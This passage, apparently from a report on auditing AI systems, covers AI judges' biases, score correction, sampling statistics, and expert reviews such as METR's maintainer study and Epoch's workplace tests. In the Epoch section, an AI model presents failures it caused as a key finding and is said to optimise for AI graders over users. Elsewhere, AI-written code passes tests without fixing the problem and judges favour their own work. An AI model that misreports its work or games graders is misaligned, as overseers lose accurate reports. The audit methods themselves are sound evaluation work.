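1. The specialists write a rubric of narrow questions, such as "Does the answer give the correct deadline?"
2. For each answer, software builds a prompt containing the caseworker's question, the assistant's answer, the current guidance and one question from the rubric.
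3. The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format, such as "pass" or "fail", and the software counts the verdicts.
4. The specialists mark some of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the auditor compares the two.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* includes one such prompt, used to grade search results. The prompt defines a scale from 0 to 3 and tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. The model then returns only a number.

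The most obvious argument for AI judges is that they save time and money. *GDPval*'s experts took over an hour for each comparison. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), AI scoring cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation. These savings allow wider coverage. At TREC 2024, human assessors working without AI help covered 27 search topics, while the AI judge covered all 301. AI judges are also consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 16 judges repeat their verdicts and found an average reliability of 0.94, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

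On some tasks, AI judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against HealthBench physicians' verdicts (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"), and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. A grader whose verdicts are close to the average view will match most individuals better than they match one another, so Gemma's higher score doesn't mean it is a better doctor.

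A judge's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, which contains people's preferences between chatbot answers, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for the worst judge to 0.88 for the best.

They also report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts (A wins, B wins or a tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the judge probably did badly on ties.

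A different judge can also change the score. *MeditronFO* graded one model with Gemma and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores, which came from another judge. The score from Gemma was 11.6 points higher on HealthBench's hard questions and 6.4 points lower on another part of the test. In *MedPsy* (2026), three judges gave different scores but ranked the main models in the same order. A consistent ranking helps a developer choose between models, but an auditor with a pass mark of 90% needs the score itself to be right.

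### Position, length and a judge's own outputs

When an AI judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, even though it was the most reliable judge in the repeat test. Repeating the same comparison can't reveal a bias that is the same every time.

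*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from 2026 language models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that the language models it used as judges favoured the first answer on every criterion and in all five languages it tested, but these included older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini. An office that picks a cheap judge should therefore test it with the answers in both orders.

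The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, while *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias related to length in all five of its 2026 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers without improving them. Three judges preferred the padded answers, Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. This tests the effect of length more directly than a correlation across ordinary pairs, where longer answers may really be better. An auditor can do the same by padding some answers and checking whether the marks change.

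Whether judges favour their own outputs is harder to establish. Patwardhan and colleagues' grader, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it graded work from OpenAI's more capable models. They take this as a sign of self-preference, but another possible cause is that a model that gets a hard question wrong may also miss the mistake when it marks the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similar model's wrong answer, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

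In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges stopped favoring their own work when authorship was hidden. The judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. So the auditor should remove any sign of authorship and, where possible, use a judge from a different developer.

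Adding more AI judges helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a test in which language models judged the cases that a specialised grading model had most confidently got wrong, and about 96% of their verdicts repeated its errors.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

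An auditor who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can use a formula to correct the overall score. A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails.

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the guidance assistant's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The true share of correct answers is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1), or about 86%. In a set of 1,000 answers, 862 would then be correct and 138 wrong. The judge would pass about 845 of the correct answers and 55 of the wrong ones, for a total of 900. If the office set a pass mark of 90%, the assistant would pass on the raw score but fail on the corrected one.

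*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates the accuracy of weak systems and underestimates the accuracy of strong ones. The judge in this example overestimates the accuracy of any assistant whose true accuracy is below about 95%.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, specialists have to mark a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. Specificity is usually harder to estimate because it depends on wrong answers, and a good assistant produces few of them. The corrected rate would be 83% if the specificity were 0.50 instead of 0.60, and 88% if it were 0.70. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot of correct and wrong answers, then using the results to decide how many more of each to mark.

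The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the judge's verdicts contain almost no information, and the formula greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against calibrating a judge on one model and reusing the figures for another. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for another's. Comparing the two models with a single calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. If the benefits office's supplier replaces the model inside the assistant, the specialists should therefore mark a new calibration set.

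Sometimes it is better not to use a judge. Lee and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of human verdicts is more useful for calibrating a judge or for scoring the system directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, direct human scoring gave more precise results than any of the seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, using a judge was the better choice, even with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The formula treats the specialists' verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct the specialists' own mistakes.

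### Can AI judges replace people in search evaluation?

Researchers who study search engines have argued about this since at least 2023, when *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* set out a range of ways to divide the work of judging relevance between people and models. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open-source version of the judging method that Microsoft had developed for Bing.

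*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* concludes that automatic grades can replace human ones for ranking search systems. It ranked 77 sets of search results from TREC 2024 twice, once with grades from UMBRELA and once with grades from human assessors. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Having people check or edit the model's grades brought no clear improvement.

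Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that the high correlation comes partly from very poor systems, which any method can rank at the bottom. Among the best 20 systems, the correlation fell to 0.51, which means that human and model grades put roughly a quarter of system pairs in opposite order. Only 27 topics had fully human grades, so some of that disagreement may be noise.

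Their other objection is that a model that can grade search results can also produce them. One team built a system that ordered its results by a language model's grades, to try to fool the automatic assessment. The system ranked 5th on UMBRELA's grades and 28th on human assessors' grades. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The results improved by human standards, but UMBRELA could no longer measure them properly. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human assessors' grades.

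Many researchers now take a middle position. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) argues that AI judges should reduce human effort without replacing it. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that models and people often mark different parts of a document as useful. TREC 2025 kept its human assessors and made automatic grading a separate task for participants.

For an audit, the objections matter more than the high correlation, because the benefits office needs to know whether caseworkers are getting the right passages, not how 77 search systems rank. The same 2024 study shows that individual grades are much less dependable than rankings. UMBRELA and the assessors agreed that 263 passages were perfectly relevant, but UMBRELA gave the top grade to another 384 that the assessors put one grade lower. Smaller models can be worse. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026),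 in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models and found that the models overrated between 45% and 67% of passages, usually with high confidence. If the assistant's search step already uses a language model to order its passages, a judge built on the same model will tend to rate that order highly, including its mistakes.

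## How many outputs must be checked, and which ones?

Whether an audit can draw conclusions about thousands of outputs from a few hundred depends on how the auditor picks them.

| Sample | How the auditor picks outputs | Example | Does it support a claim about the whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every output has the same chance | 200 answers drawn from last month's log | Yes |
| Stratified | A random draw from each of several groups | 100 routine questions and 100 unusual ones | Yes, if the auditor weights each group by its real share |
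| Risk-based | More checks where errors are likelier or do more harm | Mostly answers about refusing a claim | Only if every output had a known chance of selection |
| Judgemental | The auditor chooses | Answers that caseworkers complained about | No |

The last column follows the rule, explained in The Tax Adviser's *Managing tax audits using sampling techniques*, that every record needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. The auditor can then weight the results to correct for any deliberate imbalance in the sample. Suppose 90% of the guidance assistant's questions are routine, but the auditor checks 100 routine questions and 100 unusual ones. If the assistant gets 95 of the routine questions and 70 of the unusual ones right, its raw accuracy is 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. Weighted by the real share of each type, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%.

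Weighting cannot turn results from a judgemental sample into an estimate of the overall error rate. If the office checks 40 answers that caseworkers complained about and finds 25 wrong, it has 25 faults to fix but cannot tell how common such faults are. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US tax inspectorate, includes the same caution about its own judgemental sample. Such samples are still often the quickest way to find faults, so an auditor may want both a judgemental and a random sample, with separate results for each.

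Who chooses the sample also matters. European Union rules from 2024 on audits of very large online platforms require auditors to choose it without interference from the platform. The auditors must take account of changes to the service during the audit period, and justify the sample size and sampling method in their report.

### How precise is a score of 90%?

Suppose specialists mark 200 randomly chosen answers and find 180 correct. Another 200 would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion:

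Interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, this gives (0.9096 ± 0.0427) / 1.0192, or about 85% to 93%. An office that requires 90% accuracy therefore can't tell whether the assistant meets the standard. At least 189 of the 200 answers would have to be correct for the whole interval to lie above 90%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many answers.

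Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives nearly the same result here but fails on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that, on simulated data with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, the simpler formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson's for samples of 15 to 100.

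Both formulas assume that the answers are independent. If the 200 questions cover only 20 pages of guidance, one outdated page could make ten answers wrong. In the extreme case, the assistant gets all the questions about a page right or all of them wrong, so the audit has in effect tested only 20 items, and the interval for 18 out of 20 is 70% to 97%. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common adjustment for such clusters still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Drawing questions from more pages is an easier fix.

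### Why 90% and 92% can't be ranked

Now suppose a rival assistant gets 184 out of 200 right, or 92%. If each assistant answered its own random sample, the 95% interval for the difference is:

2 points ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.92 × 0.08/200) = 2 points ± 5.6 points

The rival could be nearly 8 points better or nearly 4 points worse. The office would need about 3,200 questions for each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference.

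Giving both assistants the same questions usually helps, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Only the questions on which they differ then count. But even the most favourable split, where the rival gets four questions right that the first assistant misses and they match on the other 196, isn't enough here. If two equally good assistants differed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight. The office would do better to choose on price or speed, or to test more questions.

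### When the sample contains no serious errors

If an audit finds no serious errors in 300 random answers, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which statisticians call the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a tool for estimating counts, accepts a 10% chance of finding no errors instead of 5%, which lowers the limit to about 2.3 divided by the sample size.

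A serious error rate of 1% can affect many people. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users asked the UK government's chatbot 26,000 questions in two pilots. At a 1% error rate, 260 of the answers would be seriously wrong. If the service answered ten times as many questions, the limit from a clean sample of 300 would still be 1%, but ten times as many people would be affected. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports more than 15,000 further questions within weeks of the soft launch.

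To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000, the office would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen answers and find no serious errors. That is more answers than both pilots produced, and marking them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. If one serious error turned up, the office would need to check about 47,000 answers in total without finding a second.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, on a test of 520 prompts. If a safety fix halves the rate, the chance rises to 77%, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the fix worked. For harms that occur 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to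 keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%.

For rare harms, Kaur proposes a test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, and an auditor would have to establish the real ones first. The benefits office could write questions about the rules that the assistant is most likely to get dangerously wrong. This would show whether the assistant can make such mistakes, but not how often it makes them in ordinary use.

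### How many cases does each group need?

An overall score can hide poor performance for one group, so auditors also want separate scores for each language, region or patient group. If 5% of the questions users ask the assistant are in Welsh, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten Welsh questions. The table shows how imprecise a score of 90% is when the group is small.

| Cases in the group | Correct | 95% interval |
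|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 30 | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

About 100 cases are enough to notice that a system does very badly on a group, and about 400 are enough to estimate its score for that group to within about three points. Comparing two groups takes more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between scores of 90% and 80%, each group needs about 200 cases, and for a gap between 90% and 85%, each needs nearly 700. A stratified sample can include enough cases from a small group without making the whole audit enormous. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for groups of unequal size.

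Measuring recall for a group takes far more checking. If 1% of claims contain an error, the office has to review about 10,000 claims from a region to find 100 faulty ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a lender rejects half of all applicants, all four members of a group would be rejected by chance one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

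*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) notes that an audit finds no gap between groups whether they are treated equally or the sample is too small to reveal a difference. An audit report should therefore state the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected.

Checking many groups also creates false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups that are all served equally well, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Lowering each test's chance of a false alarm to 0.25% (5% divided by 20) keeps the overall chance below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect.

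### Auditing again after every update

Repeated audits also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the assistant's accuracy is exactly on target, and the office tests a fresh sample after each monthly update, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The risk is greater if the auditor recalculates after every answer and stops as soon as the result looks significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that an auditor who keeps recalculating this way is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

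Anytime-valid methods keep the error rate fixed however often the auditor looks at the results. They can be thought of as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a pot of 1 and, before seeing each verdict, bets against the system at odds that would be fair if the system were exactly on target. If the system meets its target, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the pot ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who stops and raises the alarm when the pot reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a system that meets its target.

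Suppose the target is 90% and the auditor bets that accuracy is 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the pot by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. Four wrong answers and five correct ones would turn a pot of 1 into about 23, which is enough to stop.

The office could carry the same pot from one update to the next, and the 5% limit would apply to the whole series. But a year of good answers would shrink the pot almost to nothing, so a fault introduced by the latest update would take a long time to detect. Zhou and colleagues handle faults that appear late by splitting the original stake among bets that start at different times.

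Ordinary monitoring alarms need more care. Roy and colleagues tested one on simulated patients and found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which patients the simulation happened to generate than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one set of patients did not transfer to another.

### Searching for faults while keeping the statistics valid

Zhou and colleagues use the betting method to let an auditor hunt for weak spots. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a set share of cases, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system scores below a threshold. The audit then runs as follows:

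1. The auditor marks a few randomly chosen cases.
2. A small prediction model learns from the verdicts which kinds of case the AI system tends to get wrong.
3. The auditor draws the next case from the group with the worst predicted score, or explores less familiar cases if no group looks bad enough.
4. The new verdict updates a pot that bets on there being a failure mode. If this pot reaches 20, the system fails.
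5. After a set number of cases, 40 in the main experiments, a second pot starts betting that the search has not found a failure mode. If this one reaches 20, the system passes.

The second pot has to wait because the search might still succeed. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can do better than chance at passing a system before the search budget runs out.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated system weak in chemistry. The adaptive search detected the weakness much more often than plans fixed in advance. An auditor who already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

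The second experiment used a real system that extracts details such as housing problems and drug use from hospital notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the best adaptive method again beat the fixed plans, and it learned to concentrate on the weakest categories with no prior information about which they were.

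A system can pass an audit because the search missed its failures. In the first experiment, the fixed plans often passed systems that had a real failure mode, because they rarely checked the cases where it occurred. All the auditors were computer programs, so the experiments don't show how well a human specialist would do. The search also deliberately favours hard cases, so the benefits office would still need a random sample to estimate average accuracy.

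### Making expert time go further

One way to save specialists' time is to have two AI judges mark every answer and send a specialist only the ones they disagree on. Suppose the judges both pass 850 of 1,000 answers, both fail 50 and disagree on 100. A specialist marks the 100 and finds 50 wrong. The office adds the 50 that both judges failed and reports 90% accuracy. If 40 of the 850 answers that both judges passed are also wrong, true accuracy is 86%, but nobody will notice because no person checked those answers. This risk is serious because AI judges often make the same mistakes. A specialist who marked a random 100 of the 850 would find about five errors, which scales up to roughly 40 across all 850.

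Another approach, prediction-powered inference, uses a few human verdicts to correct a judge's score without estimating its sensitivity and specificity:

Corrected score = judge's score on the large set − (judge's score − specialists' score on the small set)

Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 5,000 answers. On another 200 random answers, the judge passes 92% and specialists pass 88%, so the judge is too generous by four points. Subtracting those four points from 90% gives a corrected score of 86%. This is lower than the specialists' 88% because the 200 answers seem to have been slightly better than average, given the judge's higher pass rate on them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this kind of estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased.

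The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge matches the specialists. If they disagree on 14 of the 200 answers, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a margin of about 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 for the specialists' verdicts alone. This is equivalent to having about 290 specialist verdicts instead of 200. Arawjo reports a similar gain, equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, when the squared correlation between judge and human is 0.4, and advises against using a judge when that figure is below 0.2. The method needs at least 15 human labels, and preferably many more. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time, so a judge may sometimes add little.

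Judge scores need correction even when they agree closely with human ratings. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level researchers often call almost perfect.

The correction can introduce bias if the human-marked answers aren't a random sample. If specialists mark only short, easy answers, where the judge makes few mistakes, the office will underestimate how much the judge overrates the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods also assume that earlier results did not influence which cases people marked. An auditor who has been searching for faults should therefore draw a new random sample for the correction or use a newer version designed for adaptive sampling.

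## What do domain experts notice that automatic scores miss?

An automatic check catches only the faults its writer thought of. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI on tax work and comes from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers. In one example, a homeowner called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to complete the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly replied that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that sellers must have lived in the property for two of the previous five years, or that Anna would therefore stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A check on whether both dates qualify would pass this answer, but a tax adviser would want it to include the deadline because house sales often run late.

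The auditor can add the deadline to the rubric only after somebody notices it is missing. Structured feedback records what experts notice in a form the auditor can count.

### Designing the form

The benefits office should ask the caseworkers who act on the assistant's answers, as well as its policy specialists. Including some new recruits helps, because experienced caseworkers may fill a gap in an answer from memory without noticing the gap.

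The reviewers should see a random sample of the answers that the automatic checks have already scored, so that the auditor can compare the reviewers' judgment of each answer with its automatic score. The sample should also include some answers that colleagues wrote and the office accepted, to show how strict the reviewers are. As in the review of flagged claims, the reviewers should not know who or what wrote an answer or whether it passed the automatic checks.

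| Question on the form | Possible replies | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Could you use this answer as it is? | Yes or no | The share of usable answers |
| What is the main fault? | Wrong rule, missing information, misses the question, hard to follow, other | What to repair |
| What would happen if a colleague acted on it? | Nothing, a delay, a wrong payment, a wrongful refusal | How serious the fault is |
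| How long would it take you to put right? | Minutes | Whether the assistant saves time |
| How confident are you? | 1 to 10 | Which verdicts need a second reviewer |
| Anything else? | Free comment | Faults that the form has no category for |

The type of fault and its severity need separate questions because one doesn't determine the other. An answer that gets a form's colour wrong does no harm, while one that leaves out a deadline can cost someone a month's rent. Answers to the question about repair time can change the assessment of the whole system. If a caseworker can look up a rule in six minutes but needs eight to repair a bad answer, they would have been quicker without the assistant.

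Free-text comments take longer to analyse, but they are the only place where a reviewer can report something the auditor didn't expect. If many reviewers choose "other" and then describe the same problem, the next version of the form should have a category for it.

Suppose the automatic checks and the caseworkers both judge the same 200 answers:

| | Usable as it is | Not usable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
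| Passes the checks | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| Fails the checks | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

Of the assistant's answers, 85% passed the checks, and the caseworkers found 71% usable. The auditor should start with the 34 unusable answers that passed, because they contain the faults that the checks don't cover. The six usable answers that failed may have done so because some checks are too strict.

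### Would maintainers accept the code?

The most detailed published comparison of this kind is a March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined whether software maintainers would merge AI-written changes that pass an automatic grader. Maintainers decide which of the changes programmers submit to a shared project are merged into the main code. The changes in the study were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects. An AI system tries to fix each problem, and the grader runs tests on the result.

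Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they do in real reviews, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They saw the same problem several times with different solutions, but METR checked and found no sign that the repetition made them stricter or more lenient.

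The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions. They also recorded the main reason for any rejection, how close the change was to being ready (from 0 to 100%), how long the review took, how long they would need to write the change themselves and how confident they were, and they added free-form comments. METR made allowances for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests.

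The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. Reviewers who turn down about a third of accepted work will probably turn down some good AI work too, so METR divided every maintainer score by 0.68. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, 60 of its changes pass the tests, and maintainers would merge 25. The adjustment raises the maintainer score from 25% to about 37% (25 / 0.68), which narrows the gap from 35 points to 23. The grader's score stays at 60% because every human change passed the tests.

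The real averages were close to these. Maintainers' scores were 35 points below the grader's before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even allowing for their strictness, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The 95% interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example above, the gap would be about 14 points with a baseline of 54% and 29 points with a baseline of 80%. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than it looks, but there is little doubt that a gap exists.

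It is also unclear why maintainers rejected so much accepted work. They rated the average human change 90% ready, so they often wanted only small improvements. They also lacked the automatic tools that normally check a change during review. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting any AI change that passed the tests and maintainers rated at least 80% ready. The adjusted scores were still about half the grader's.

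The form offered three reasons for rejecting a change:

- Core functionality, if the change didn't fix the problem or had bugs.
- Breaks other code, if it damaged something else in the project.
- Code quality, if it was too long, for example, or ignored the project's style.

Some changes passed every test without properly fixing the reported problem. More often, the categories show differences between models that the pass rate doesn't capture. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the share of changes that maintainers would merge, but many more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. The grader passed 61 of GPT-5's changes and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but GPT-5's code quality was much worse. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model would complete on half of its attempts. The estimates were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes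 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on the grader's results, but 2 minutes and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

METR does not conclude that models cannot write code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise after getting comments, and better instructions might remove many of the quality problems. The models tested are also old by now. The study covers only one benchmark, and METR says it has only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time.

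The gap also varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so these results can't show whether pytest has higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR's *Research Update* had found a similar gap in August 2025, on 18 tasks from two other projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR staff, who were not maintainers, judged none of the 15 changes they reviewed ready to merge. Four of those changes had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The tasks had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours, so a change that passed could still save time, though less than if it had been ready to merge.

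### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Tests can check code automatically, but much office work has no automatic grader. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has given models its own employees' tasks and graded the results as it would grade an employee's work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round of tests from October with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no help.

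The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

Epoch's staff noticed faults that are hard to write a check for in advance. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' answers too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment had finished and the report had a findings section would have passed this work. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

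In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI judge might not have found the same faults.

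The 17-point gap is striking because the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.2's score as 174, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, put Astra level with it. The index would be little help to an office choosing between the two, but if the office's work resembled Epoch's, it would probably regret choosing Astra.

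Epoch's staff know what good work looks like in these jobs, but they may also grade harshly a machine that could replace them. That could lower every model's score, though it would not explain why one model did so much better than another. The small number of tasks is a more serious concern, since one or two very bad results can move the average a long way. Comments from other users are consistent with Epoch's results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on Astra, and thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly even when that isn't what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of other people's reactions, so it is weaker evidence than Epoch's grading.

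Strict human grading can still show progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI work on freelance projects with work by paid professionals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

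### Audits led by users

Maintainers and researchers know their own work well, but not everyone else's. People who use a system every day or are affected by it sometimes find faults that no specialist thought to look for.

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named a practice that already existed, in which users find and test faults in the systems they use. One of their cases is Twitter's tool for cropping photo previews. In 2020, users noticed that if a tall picture contained a Black face and a white face, the preview often showed only the white one. Other users then posted test pictures, changing the order of the faces and other details to see what made a difference. Twitter said that it had tested the tool before release and found no evidence of racial bias. The users had shown that the fault existed, and the company later ran a larger, systematic analysis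 that measured how common it was. That analysis found a modest preference for white faces, and Twitter stopped cropping most photos automatically.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, wanted one person without technical training to be able to audit a whole system. Their tool, IndieLabel, works on systems that score online comments for toxicity:

1. The user rates a small number of comments.
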